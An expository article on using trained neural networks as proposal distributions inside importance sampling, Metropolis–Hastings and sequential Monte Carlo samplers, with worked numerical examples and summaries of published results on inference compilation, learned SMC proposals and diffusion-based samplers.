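# Neural networks as proposals inside asymptotically exact samplers

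## Proposals, targets and the correction step

Monte Carlo methods estimate properties of a probability distribution by drawing random values from it and averaging. Statisticians use them to infer from data quantities that nobody can observe directly, and physicists use them to compute the average behaviour of materials and fields. In most problems of interest, nobody knows how to draw from the right distribution. The standard solution is to draw from a more convenient one and correct for the mismatch by weighting the draws or rejecting some of them. The closer the two distributions are, the less correction is needed, and since the late 2010s researchers have trained neural networks to supply the convenient distribution.

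A neural network used as a proposal is opaque, and it may be badly wrong in ways its users never discover. Under fairly mild conditions, the corrected answer still approaches the true one as the number of draws grows. Many people who build these samplers conclude that a bad network can slow the sampler but cannot give them a wrong answer, though it is less clear how far this holds with limited computing time. The same reasoning also appears in AI safety.

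### A posterior without its constant

Suppose someone tosses a possibly biased coin once and sees heads. How probable is it now that the coin's chance of heads exceeds 0.7? This is the opening example of van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*. Write $x$ for the coin's chance of heads, and say that before the toss every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible (the prior). The probability of seeing heads given $x$ (the likelihood) is $x$ itself. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the total, which gives the posterior:

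$$p(x \mid \text{heads}) = \frac{p(\text{heads} \mid x)\,p(x)}{\int p(\text{heads} \mid x')\,p(x')\,dx'} = \frac{x}{1/2} = 2x .$$

The area under $2x$ to the right of 0.7 is 0.51, so one toss has raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.51.

The difficulty lies in the denominator, which is an easy integral here but not in the textbook's other example, a Captcha (the distorted text that websites use to tell people from bots). The model is a program that picks a random string of characters and renders it as a noisy image, and the task is to infer which string produced a given image. Multiplying prior by likelihood is routine for any one candidate string, but the denominator is a sum over every possible string, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Six characters drawn from upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits give about 57 billion candidates, before counting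 the program's random choices about distortion and noise. Without the denominator, one can still compute that one string is twice as probable as another, but not how probable either is.

Statistical physics has the same structure. A system at inverse temperature $\beta$ occupies a state $s$ with probability $e^{-\beta E(s)}/Z$, where the energy $E(s)$ is simple to compute and the constant $Z$ is a sum or integral over all states.

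In both fields, then, the *target*, the distribution one wants to sample, has the form

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\gamma(x)}{Z},$$

with a function $\gamma$ that a computer can evaluate at any point and a constant $Z$ that it cannot feasibly compute. A sampler has to get by on $\gamma$ alone.

### Importance weights

Importance sampling draws from a *proposal* $q$, a distribution that someone has chosen because it is easy to draw from, and attaches to each draw an *importance weight*

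$$w(x) = \frac{\gamma(x)}{q(x)} .$$

States that the proposal produces too rarely get large weights, and states that it produces too often get small ones. (Strictly, the importance weight is $\pi(x)/q(x)$. Using $\gamma$ in place of $\pi$ multiplies every weight by the same unknown $Z$.)

Now let $f$ be whatever one wants to average, for instance a function equal to 1 when the Captcha string starts with "a" and 0 otherwise. The average of $w(x)f(x)$ over draws from $q$ approaches $Z$ times the wanted answer, because the $q$ in the denominator of the weight cancels the $q$ that governs the draws. That leaves an unknown $Z$, but the plain average of the weights approaches $Z$ too, by the same cancellation with $f = 1$. Dividing the first average by the second removes it and gives the *self-normalised* estimator:

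$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^N w(x_i)\,f(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^N w(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q .$$

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, which statisticians use to compare models. The ratio is biased for a fixed number of draws, but it converges to the right answer as $N$ grows, provided that $q$ is nonzero wherever the target is.

As an example, let $\gamma$ take the values 6, 3 and 1 on three states, so that $Z = 10$, and let the proposal be a poor one that favours the least probable state.

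| State | $\gamma$ | Target $\pi$ | Proposal $q$ | Weight $w = \gamma/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The mean weight under the proposal is $0.2 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 10$, which is the normalizing constant. Suppose ten draws are exactly in proportion to $q$: two of state 1, three of state 2 and five of state 3. The total weights for the three states are then 60, 30 and 10, and the estimator returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real draws will usually deviate from these proportions. With one draw of state 1, three of state 2 and six of state 3, the estimate for state 1 is $30/72$, or about 0.42.

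Two draws of state 1 carry 60 percent of the total weight in the tidy sample, so the ten draws hold less information than ten draws from the target would. The *effective sample size* (ESS) puts a number on this:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} .$$

For the tidy sample, the effective sample size (ESS) is $100^2/2120$, about 4.7. Dividing by the number of draws gives a fraction of 0.47. If the proposal equalled the target, all weights would be the same and the fraction would be 1. If one draw far outweighed all the others combined, the ESS would be close to one sample. The formula uses only the weights of states that the sampler has drawn.

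### The Metropolis correction

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) makes the correction by rejection. The sampler sits at a current state, draws a candidate from the proposal, and either moves there or stays where it is and counts the current state again. In general the proposal may depend on the current state. When it does not, as with many neural proposals, the sampler moves from $x$ to a candidate $x'$ with probability

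$$\alpha(x \to x') = \min\left(1, \frac{\gamma(x')\,q(x)}{\gamma(x)\,q(x')}\right) = \min\left(1, \frac{w(x')}{w(x)}\right).$$

*Neural Triangular Transport Maps* (2025) gives the second form for a network that samples particle physics fields on a grid. This form uses the same weights as before, and the unknown $Z$ cancels in the ratio.

In the three-state example the sampler accepts a move from state 1 to state 3 with probability $2/30$, and it always accepts the reverse move. These probabilities are right because they balance the traffic between the two states. If the chain is in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 3 with probability 0.1, as the target requires, then the flow in each direction is

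$$1 \to 3: \quad \pi(1)\,q(3)\,\alpha(1 \to 3) = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{30} = 0.02$$
$$3 \to 1: \quad \pi(3)\,q(1)\,\alpha(3 \to 1) = 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.02$$

Statisticians call this equality *detailed balance*. When it holds for every pair of states, a chain whose state already follows the target continues to follow it. Nothing depends on these particular numbers. Since $\pi(x) = q(x)w(x)/Z$, the flow from any $x$ to any other $x'$ is

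$$\pi(x)\,q(x')\,\alpha(x \to x') = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(x)\,q(x')\min\big(w(x), w(x')\big),$$

and swapping $x$ and $x'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The argument works for any $q$ at all, good or bad, and the claim about neural proposals draws on exactly this freedom.

When $q$ matches the target poorly, the chain can stay in one state for many steps. Here $q$ proposes state 1 in only a fifth of all steps, although state 1 has a target probability of 60 percent, so the chain makes up the difference by staying there longer. It leaves state 1 with probability $0.3 \times \tfrac{10}{30} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{30}$, or about 0.13 per step, so each visit lasts 7.5 steps on average. The repeated samples add no new information.

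### Sampling in stages

In both methods, the proposal generates a complete answer in one step. This works when there are few unknowns, but all of them have to be reasonably good at the same time, so the share of good guesses falls exponentially with their number, as van de Meent and colleagues point out for proposals drawn from the prior. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) builds the answer piece by piece. It was first used in the early 1990s for systems that change over time, such as a moving object whose position must be inferred from a series of noisy readings.

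The sampler keeps a population of $N$ partial answers, usually called particles, and repeats a cycle. It *proposes*, extending each particle by one more value $x_t$ from a proposal $q_t$. It *weights* each extended particle by

$$w_t = \frac{\gamma_t(h, x_t)}{\gamma_{t-1}(h)\;q_t(x_t \mid h)},$$

where $h$ stands for the values that the particle already held and $\gamma_t$ is the unnormalised target for the first $t$ values. Then it *resamples*: it draws $N$ particles with replacement from the population, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that promising particles multiply and hopeless ones disappear. Resampling the ten tidy draws of the three-state example would, on average, turn their counts of 2, 3 and 5 into 6, 3 and 1. Only the last target in the sequence has to be the one of real interest. The earlier ones are there to steer the population, and the designer can choose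 them freely.

Resampling makes a large difference over long sequences. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, a tutorial by Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), shows this on a small test model with ten particles. After ten steps, the average log density per step (higher is better) is −2.76 without resampling and −2.47 with it. After forty steps, it is −9.86 without resampling and −2.77 with it. Without resampling, one particle soon holds nearly all the weight. But particles that survive many rounds of resampling tend to descend from the same few ancestors, which leaves very little variety in the early values. Many implementations therefore resample only when the ESS falls below $N/2$.

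### What a network has to supply

The formulas above require the sampler to draw $x$ from the proposal $q$ and evaluate its density $q(x)$. *Using probabilistic programs as proposals* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2018) turns these requirements into a software interface with two procedures. One returns a sample with its probability, and the other returns the probability of a value supplied to it, which a Metropolis step needs for the reverse move. A network that produces excellent samples but no density does not fit the basic formulas.

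The simplest way to meet the requirement is to have the network output the parameters of a familiar distribution. The network in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) takes the data and a description of the model as input and returns the mean and precision matrix of a Gaussian, which is easy to sample from and whose density is easy to compute. A Gaussian approximates many posteriors poorly, and most work in physics uses one of two more flexible designs.

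An *autoregressive* network produces the unknowns one at a time. Białas, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling the XY model with an attention-based neural network*, apply one to a standard model of magnetism, a square grid of small arrows that each point in some direction in the plane. Given the arrows so far, the network outputs a distribution for the next arrow's angle; the sampler draws the angle and moves on. The density of the finished grid is the product of the conditional densities along the way, for grids of up to $96 \times 96$ arrows. A *normalizing flow* works on all the unknowns together. The sampler draws a vector $z$ from a standard Gaussian density $p_0$ and passes it through an invertible network $T$. Because $T$ is invertible, the density of the result $x = T(z)$ follows from the change-of-variables rule,

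$$\log q(x) = \log p_0\big(T^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial T^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right| ,$$

in which the last term accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around $x$.

Samples from a network can sometimes be corrected even when the network cannot supply their density. When a network steers a random motion over many small steps, countless paths can end at the same point, and the density there is a sum over all of them. Qian (2026), in *Neural Non-Equilibrium Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Corrected Boltzmann Sampling*, instead bases the correction on the probability of the whole path, comparing the path forwards with the same path in reverse. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka deal with a related case, a proposal program with hidden random choices. They rerun the program several times with its output held fixed, average the resulting probabilities to estimate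 the density, and prove (for discrete choices) that importance sampling and Metropolis steps using this estimate keep their long-run guarantees.

Training adjusts the network until $q$ resembles the target, and two measures of the mismatch are common. The *forward* Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(\pi/q)]$, averages over the target and becomes very large when the proposal gives little probability to a region where the target has substantial probability. The *reverse* KL divergence, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(q/\pi)]$, averages over draws from the proposal, so a region the proposal never visits contributes nothing to it directly.

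The choice between forward and reverse KL matters even with three states. Suppose a proposal never produces state 3 and splits its draws between states 1 and 2 in the correct ratio of two to one. Its forward KL is infinite, but its reverse KL is only 0.11, well below the 0.58 of the proposal in the table, which covers every state. Training on reverse KL would therefore favour the proposal that misses state 3. Białas and colleagues still train on reverse KL, as is typical for neural samplers in physics, because it needs only the energy function and no existing samples from the target. Forward KL needs such samples or, where available, simulated pairs of answers and data.

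### The claim

Białas and colleagues write that once a sampler applies importance weights or a Metropolis step, the quality of the network's training determines "the statistical error, not the correctness of the result". Their one condition, stated above, is that the network must give positive probability wherever the target does.

In *Learned proposals in trans-dimensional inference are optimal at equilibrium, not during assembly*, Sasli, Karnesis and colleagues (2026) reconstruct signals, including gravitational waves, as a sum of an unknown number of short wave packets. A normalizing flow proposes new packets to add, and they retrain it on the chain's own history every 100 iterations while the sampler is running. Because the Metropolis correction leaves the target unchanged for any network, they conclude that "no validation of the flow is ever required". They still use a *defensive mixture*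 as the proposal, which gives the prior a fixed weight of 0.15 alongside the flow so that every region keeps some chance of a visit.

Similar statements are common in the sampling literature. The title of *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Physical Observables with Neural Samplers*, by Nicoli, Nakajima and colleagues (2019), states the long-run guarantee. According to *Stochastic Path Sampler For Lattice Field Theory* (2026), the Metropolis step removes whatever bias remains from the network's limited flexibility and from dividing continuous motion into finite steps. The claim also appears outside work on neural networks. *Conditional Stochastic User Equilibrium as a Gibbs Distribution* (2026), which samples traffic flows on a road network with a hand-designed proposal, proves that a family of proposal rules gives an exact sampler and adds that the choice of rule "affects efficiency only".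 The idea is as old as the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, and using a trained network only replaces $q$ with a proposal that nobody can inspect.

The guarantee matters because *amortised inference*, the obvious alternative, lacks it. Amortised inference trains a network once on simulated examples, and the network then returns an approximate posterior for any new data set, often within milliseconds. Without correction, the answer is "only as accurate as the network", as Sasli and colleagues put it. Drawing more samples does not help. Ten million unweighted draws from the proposal in the table give a very precise estimate of 0.2 for the share of state 1, but the correct value is 0.6.

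Białas and colleagues make the same comparison for the free energy, a physical quantity that depends on $\log Z$. Without correction, the network's estimate of $\log Z$ is the average of $\log w$, which converges to 1.72 in the three-state example. The true value is $\log 10$, or 2.30. The gap of 0.58 is the reverse KL divergence of the proposal, and more draws do not reduce it. The corrected estimate is the logarithm of the average weight, and its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

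The only way to make an uncorrected network more accurate is to change the network itself. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) divides the error of one family of such networks into three parts, caused by imperfect optimisation, finite training data, and the limits of what the architecture can represent. Only a larger class of networks reduces the last part. Using uncorrected network updates in a Markov chain does not solve this problem, because small errors can persist and build up from step to step. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) proves that the average error of the individual updates can be arbitrarily small while the chain's long-run distribution is still inaccurate.

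Amortised inference can be combined with correction if both $\gamma$ and the network's density can be evaluated. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) applies an already trained network to data from individual participants, then reweights its samples against the explicit model, smoothing the largest weights. For one participant, the network's posterior was slightly off and reweighting corrected it. For some of the other data sets, the network's posterior was so far from the true one that importance sampling became inefficient and unreliable, and a diagnostic computed from the weights detected this.

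## Inference compilation and learned proposals for sequential Monte Carlo

Training a proposal by minimizing forward KL requires samples from the target, which can't be sampled directly. When the model is a program, it can generate training samples itself, because running it forwards takes little compute. Each run draws hidden values and then generates a data set from them, so the hidden values are an exact posterior sample for that simulated data set. In *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, Le, Baydin and Wood (2017) turned this into a general method for training a proposal for a given probabilistic program, and physicists later applied it to simulators of particle collisions.

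### From a program to a proposal

A *probabilistic program* is ordinary code with two extra instructions. *Sample* draws a random value from a stated distribution, and *observe* ties a random quantity to a value in the data. A run's *trace* is the record of all the values it draws. Because the code can branch and loop, traces differ in length. A clustering program, for example, might draw the number of clusters and then a centre and a spread for each.

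Inference compilation has four steps:

1. The software replaces every observe instruction with a sample instruction, so that the program generates data as well. Each run now yields a pair: hidden values $x$ and a data set $y$.
2. A network trains on an endless stream of such pairs. Its core is a recurrent network, which works through a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forwards. At each random choice the core receives an encoding of the whole data set, the previous value drawn, and a label for the current choice. A separate output layer for that choice turns the core's state into the parameters of a proposal distribution. If a run reaches a choice that no earlier run has reached, the software adds a new layer on the spot.
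3. When real data arrive, the program and the network run together. At every sample instruction the sampler draws from the network's distribution instead of the program's own.
4. Each finished run receives the weight

$$w = \prod_{n} g_n(y_n \mid x)\;\prod_{t} \frac{f_t(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{q_t(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, y)} ,$$

where $f_t$ is the program's own distribution for choice $t$ and $g_n$ is its distribution for observation $n$.

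The numerators multiply to prior times likelihood, so the weight is the usual $\gamma/q$. The program supplies all of $\gamma$, and the network affects the weight only through $q$. In programs that redraw a value until it meets some condition, these weights can have infinite variance. Training is slow but happens once per program, which is why the method is called "compilation".

### Why training needs no posterior samples

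The training goal is a small forward KL divergence for many data sets at once, so Le and colleagues average it over the data sets that the program generates. Write $\phi$ for the network's parameters. Averaging over $p(y)$ and then over $p(x \mid y)$ is the same as averaging over the joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,q_\phi(x \mid y)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[-\log q_\phi(x \mid y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[\log p(x \mid y)\big].$$

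The last term contains the unknown posterior but does not depend on $\phi$, so its gradient is zero. The remaining term is the average negative log density that the proposal assigns to the true hidden values of simulated runs. Training does not require evaluating the posterior or sampling from it, and the program need not be differentiable.

The coin from the previous section shows this at work. Draw the chance of heads $x$ uniformly, toss the coin once, and keep the runs that come up heads. Suppose the proposal for these runs has the form $q_a(x) = a\,x^{a-1}$, with one trainable parameter $a$. At $a = 1$ it equals the prior. Over many kept runs, the average of $-\log q_a(x)$ approaches

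$$-\log a + \frac{a-1}{2},$$

which is smallest at $a = 2$. The trained proposal is therefore $2x$, the exact posterior, although training never applied Bayes' rule. It worked because runs with a large $x$ come up heads more often and so make up more of the training set.

Like any forward KL, this loss penalizes a proposal for missing regions of the posterior, but it weights each data set by how often the program generates it. If the program would produce data like the real data only once in a billion runs, a network's 16 million training runs will probably include nothing similar, and the loss barely depends on its proposal for the real data.

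Le and colleagues ran into a related problem when they moved from simulated to real Captchas. They wrote programs that generate seven styles of Captcha and, for each style, trained a network of about 20 million parameters on roughly 16 million runs of the program. On test images generated by the same programs, they solved between 91.0 and 99.9 percent, in under a tenth of a second per image. An earlier method that ran MCMC afresh on every image took minutes. On 500 real Captchas each from Wikipedia and Facebook, their first attempts solved fewer than 10 percent. After they adjusted the programs' priors for font size and image noise over several rounds, the rates rose to 81 percent for Wikipedia and 42 percent for Facebook.

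Importance weights do not protect against a wrong program, because they correct the proposal towards the posterior that program defines. The early failures could also have come partly from running the networks on images unlike their training data, a problem that more samples would eventually have helped with. Adjusting the priors changed both the target posterior and the training data, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Le and colleagues call the danger "overfitting to the model" and recommend a program that is too broad over one that is narrow and wrong.

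Their other experiment infers clusters of points in the plane. The clusters can be listed in any order, so one data set has many equivalent answers, and the network has trouble learning them all. They therefore sorted the clusters by distance from the origin in every training run. With three clusters, the learned proposal located the centres accurately with very few particles. SMC without a learned proposal needed far more particles and was still noisy.

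### Learning from earlier sampling runs

Two papers from 2015 took their training data from the sampler itself. In *Data-driven Sequential Monte Carlo in Probabilistic Programming*, Perov, Le and Wood (2015) tracked football players in video with a program written in Anglican, the language that Le and colleagues later used. The program must decide which player each foreground pixel belongs to. They ran SMC with 5,000 particles on some training frames, then fitted a small network to the decisions in the resulting samples. On new frames, 10 particles proposed by the network reached log-weights similar to those of thousands of particles drawn from the prior.

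In Perov and colleagues' experiments, a hand-made proposal that always used the same five probabilities did about as well as the network overall and was better at detecting players in the test frames. With many particles, proposals from the prior also beat the learned ones on detection and tracking accuracy. Those measures compare the output with human annotations, so a sampler can find more probable explanations under the program and still track players less well. Perov and colleagues point out that their program only simplifies the real process.

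Gu, Ghahramani and Turner (2015), in *Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo*, kept training the proposal while the sampler ran. They also minimise forward KL, but for the data at hand, and they estimate the gradient from the particles:

$$-\nabla_\phi \mathrm{KL} \approx \sum_t \sum_i W_t^{i}\; \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi\big(x_t^{i} \mid x_{1:t-1}^{i},\, y_{1:t}\big),$$

where $W_t^i$ is the normalised weight of particle $i$ at stage $t$. Each update raises the proposal's density at the particles, most of all at those with large weights. Using the weights at each stage, rather than only the final ones, makes the estimate somewhat biased but much less noisy, because after many rounds of resampling the final particles share a handful of ancestors. A region that no particle reaches contributes nothing to the estimate, so in practice the forward KL loses some of its protection against missed regions.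 The method can also train on simulated data, as inference compilation does.

The main test is a standard benchmark in which a single hidden number changes according to a nonlinear rule with noise, and each observation is that number squared, divided by 20, plus more noise. Squaring removes the sign, so the posterior often has two peaks. The established methods used for comparison take their proposals from Kalman filters, which approximate the distribution of the next state by a Gaussian. The extended Kalman filter linearises the dynamics, and the unscented Kalman filter passes a few selected points through them.

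| Proposal | ESS | Spread of log Z estimates | Error of estimated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 36.7 | 148 | 3.27 |
| Extended Kalman | 60.2 | 407 | 3.58 |
| Unscented Kalman | 50.6 | 79 | 2.96 |
| Recurrent network, one Gaussian | 69.6 | 34 | 3.51 |
| Recurrent network, three Gaussians, given the dynamics | 76.7 | 32 | 2.51 |

The best network has the best result in every column. The plain recurrent network has a higher ESS than either Kalman proposal, but its state estimates are worse than those from the prior. Adding either the extra Gaussians or the dynamics fixed this, reducing the error to 2.61 and 2.57 respectively. Gu and colleagues warn that ESS alone is not a sufficient measure of quality, and the plain network's results support this.

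On a sequence of 1,000 steps, the unscented filter took 41 seconds, the extended filter 12, the recurrent network 2.7 and the prior 0.8. The prior could therefore have used about three times as many particles in the time the network took, which might have made up for its lower ESS. Gu and colleagues treat these times as only a rough guide because some implementations were better optimised than others.

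They also used SMC inside a Markov chain that infers the model's two noise levels. With 100 particles, proposing from the network instead of the prior made almost no difference, but with 10 particles the chain using the network reached the right region much sooner. Like the football result, this suggests that a learned proposal helps most when there are few particles.

### Looking ahead

The network of Gu and colleagues proposes $x_t$ from the observations up to time $t$. The best it can do under this restriction is the *locally optimal* proposal,

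$$q_t(x_t \mid h) \propto \frac{\gamma_t(h, x_t)}{\gamma_{t-1}(h)},$$

with $h$ again standing for the values that the particle already holds. Under this proposal, the weight at stage $t$ is the same whichever $x_t$ the sampler draws. That removes one source of uneven weights, but later observations can still show that the particle went the wrong way.

Suppose the first hidden value is A or B with equal prior probability. The first observation has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, so the locally optimal proposal chooses A 80 percent of the time. The second observation has probability 0.01 under A and 0.90 under B. Given both observations, the posterior probability of A is only about 4 percent. A sampler with ten independent particles has an 11 percent chance of starting with no B, and later reweighting or resampling cannot introduce one.

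A look-ahead sampler takes the future into account by changing the intermediate targets. It multiplies $\gamma_t$ by a *twist function* $\psi_t$, which estimates how well a partial answer will fit the observations still to come. The ideal twist is

$$\psi_t(x_{1:t}) = \int \frac{\gamma_T(x_{1:T})}{\gamma_t(x_{1:t})}\,dx_{t+1:T},$$

which in the example equals 0.01 for A and 0.90 for B. With the ideal twist, the locally optimal proposal for the new targets draws exactly from the full posterior. With a poor one the sampler loses efficiency but keeps its long-run guarantee, because $\psi_T = 1$ leaves the final target unchanged.

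Making only the proposal look ahead is not enough. Suppose a sampler proposes B 96 percent of the time, as the full posterior recommends, but keeps the original intermediate target. The weight of an A particle is then about 90 times that of a B particle, and resampling restores the old 80 to 20 split on average. This removes most of the B particles before the sampler uses the second observation, which favors them. Le and colleagues avoid this problem because their network reads the entire data set from the start and their sampler does not resample. Without resampling, however, the weights of long runs can become very uneven.

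A network can learn the twist as well as the proposal. In *Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training*, Nguyen, Dau and Thiéry (2026) describe Reinforced SMC, a 2025 method, as combining the two. Samplers that generate text from language models also use twists.

### Adding structure to proposals

A general recurrent network has to learn which hidden values depend on which. A graphical model, a fixed set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, already shows these dependencies. In *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models*, Paige and Wood (2016) reverse the arrows so that the data come first, keep only the links that the original graph implies, and train an autoregressive network for each group of variables that stay linked. They use the same loss that Le and colleagues used a year later. Programs with changing numbers of random choices have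 no fixed graph to reverse, so inference compilation follows the program's own order.

One of their examples estimates the failure rates of pumps in power plants. The network proposes each pump's rate from that pump's operating hours and failures alone, so a single small network works for all of them. Combined with a form of SMC that samples the pumps separately and then merges the samples, it gave reasonable estimates of $Z$ with as few as five particles. In a regression example, the proposals were slightly more spread out than the posterior. This is safer than being too narrow, which occasionally produces enormous weights.

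In the hardest example, the task is to infer which of 20 household devices are on at each time step from a noisy reading of their total energy use. About a million combinations are possible at each step, and many give almost the same total. Paige and Wood ran 100 particles for 30 steps. With proposals from the model's own dynamics, nearly all the particles soon descended from a single ancestor. The learned proposals preserved more lineages, but they approximate only the locally optimal proposal, so they do not account for later readings.

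People often know a quick heuristic that finds roughly the right answer. RANSAC, for instance, fits a line to data with outliers by trying many small random subsets and keeping the line that fits the most points. It doesn't quantify the uncertainty in its result, so it cannot serve as a proposal by itself. The proposal programs of Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka run such a heuristic first and then use a network to model the uncertainty around its output. A network can also set heuristic parameters that are hard to choose by hand. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka illustrate the idea on Bayesian regression with outliers, using RANSAC as the heuristic.

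Training such a program is harder because the loss includes the logarithm of the program's output density, and that density is a sum over all the random choices inside the heuristic. Rerunning the program with its output fixed gives an unbiased estimate of the density. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, so its expected value gives a lower bound on the true objective, which Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka maximise instead. Since the objective is again forward KL, they expect the trained proposal to spread out on problems where the heuristic tends to go wrong. The heuristic can remain a black box, as long as its own random draws do not depend directly on the parameters being trained.

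As samplers combine more parts, it becomes easier to get the weights wrong, and an error in the weights destroys the guarantee that the correction is there to provide. Stites, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Proposals for Probabilistic Programs with Inference Combinators*, offer four building blocks that maintain the weights automatically. *Propose* uses one program's samples as proposals for another, *resample* copies particles in proportion to their weights, *compose* runs one program on the output of another, and *extend* adds auxiliary variables to a target. Stites and colleagues prove that any permitted combination is *properly weighted*, which means that for every function $f$

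$$\mathbb{E}[w\,f(x)] = Z\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(x)]$$

(up to a constant that is the same for all $f$). The proof holds regardless of how well the networks have learned, but every random choice in the programs must have a density that the software can compute.

Their main example updates one block of variables at a time. Say that a particle holds the values $v$ and $z$, and a network proposes a new value $v'$ to replace $v$. The new weight is

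$$w' = w \cdot \frac{\gamma(v', z)\;q(v \mid z)}{\gamma(v, z)\;q(v' \mid z)} .$$

The weight includes the factor $q(v \mid z)$, even though the sampler discards $v$, because the sampler produced three values, $v$, $v'$ and $z$, and the densities compared in a weight must cover the same variables. The target covers only $v'$ and $z$, so the sampler extends it with a density for $v$. Summing the extended target over $v$ gives back the original target, so any normalised density would be valid, and the choice affects only how uneven the weights are.

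### Weights on whole paths

Diffusion samplers start from Gaussian noise and move it towards the target in perhaps a hundred or a thousand small steps, each adding a shift computed by a network and some fresh noise. They discard the many values before the final point, whose density is intractable, as in Qian's sampler. Nguyen and colleagues therefore weight whole paths in their Sequential Score Sampler (SSS).

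Let $\rho$ be a standard Gaussian, and write the target as proportional to $\rho(x)\,e^{-E(x)}$. The sampler starts at $y_0 \sim \rho$ and repeats

$$y_{n+1} = a\,y_n + c_n + \sigma\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - a^2,$$

where $c_n$ is the network's push, $\varepsilon_n$ is Gaussian noise and $a$ is slightly below 1. Without the push, every $y_n$ would simply remain a standard Gaussian. Call the step density $g$ without the push and $q$ with it. The extended target is the density of an unpushed path multiplied by $e^{-E}$ at its endpoint. Integrating out everything but the endpoint $x$ leaves $\rho(x)\,e^{-E(x)}$, which is the target. The weight of a path is therefore

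$$w = e^{-E(y_L)} \prod_{n=0}^{L-1} \frac{g(y_{n+1} \mid y_n)}{q(y_{n+1} \mid y_n)} ,$$

and every factor is a ratio of two Gaussian densities. The sampler can update $\log w$ as it goes, adding $-c_n \cdot \varepsilon_n/\sigma - \|c_n\|^2/2\sigma^2$ at each step, without storing the path.

If the network outputs zero everywhere, the product equals 1, and the method reduces to importance sampling with a Gaussian proposal and weights $e^{-E}$. For any other network, the weights are still proper, and they correct for both the network's errors and the errors from taking a finite number of steps. However, two paths to the same endpoint generally have different weights, so the path weights are at least as uneven as weights based on the endpoint density would be.

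### The Sequential Score Sampler

Without posterior samples or a program to simulate, the sampler has to produce its own training data. Nguyen and colleagues use a sequence of targets proportional to $\rho(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$, where $\beta$ rises from 0, which gives the Gaussian $\rho$, to 1, which gives the real target. One network takes $\beta$ as an input and is used at every level. An ordinary SMC run chooses the levels (7 to 40 of them in the experiments) and fills a *buffer* of samples for each.

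Training then alternates between two phases. In the first, the network generates paths at one level, and the sampler weights and resamples them. The sampler moves the survivors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that follows the energy gradient, then reweights them for the next level, where they replace the oldest samples in that level's buffer. In the second phase, the network trains on all the buffers by regression. At most noise levels, it learns to predict the *score*, the gradient of the log density of a noisy version of the target, using training labels that come from stored energy gradients or, for the molecule below, mostly from the added noise.

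The five test targets are Gaussian mixtures in 16 and 50 dimensions, with $2^{16}$ and $2^{50}$ peaks respectively; clusters of 4 and 13 interacting particles; and alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms. After training, a user can take raw samples from the network, samples corrected by weighting and resampling, or samples from the final buffer. The table gives errors against reference samples, averaged over three runs.

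| Target and measure | Raw | Corrected | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-dimensional mixture, coordinates | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.208 |
| 50-dimensional mixture, energy | 4.30 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 13 particles, energy | over 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| 13 particles, geometry | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.47 |
| Alanine dipeptide, energy | 3.86 | 1.43 | 0.26 |
| Alanine dipeptide, backbone angles | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

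Correction greatly improves the mixture results and removes the absurd energies that occur when raw samples place two particles almost on top of each other. But it makes the geometry of the 13 particles slightly worse and more than triples the molecule's average angle error, with large differences between runs. When a few paths hold most of the weight, resampling returns many copies of a few endpoints, so the proportion of samples with each molecular shape can be wrong. The corrected samples, unlike the raw ones, would be exact in the limit of infinitely many paths, but with the 10,000 paths used in this experiment, the raw samples describe the angles better.

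Correction also matters during training. On the four-particle system, Nguyen and colleagues removed only the weighting step. The network still found both typical distances between particles but sampled them in the wrong proportions. These distorted samples then entered the buffer and became training data.

Some version of SSS had the lowest average error, or tied for it, in nine of ten comparisons with three other learned samplers on the mixtures and particle systems. Two of those samplers failed to train on the available hardware for the 13 particles, so the comparison there uses their published figures. Given the same total number of energy evaluations, plain SMC had about twice the buffer's error on the 50-dimensional mixture but was slightly more accurate on the 13 particles by all three measures. On the 13 particles, even the short SMC run that initialised the buffers had lower errors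 than anything SSS produced after nine hours of training. For such a target, the network is worth training only if people reuse it to generate many new samples.

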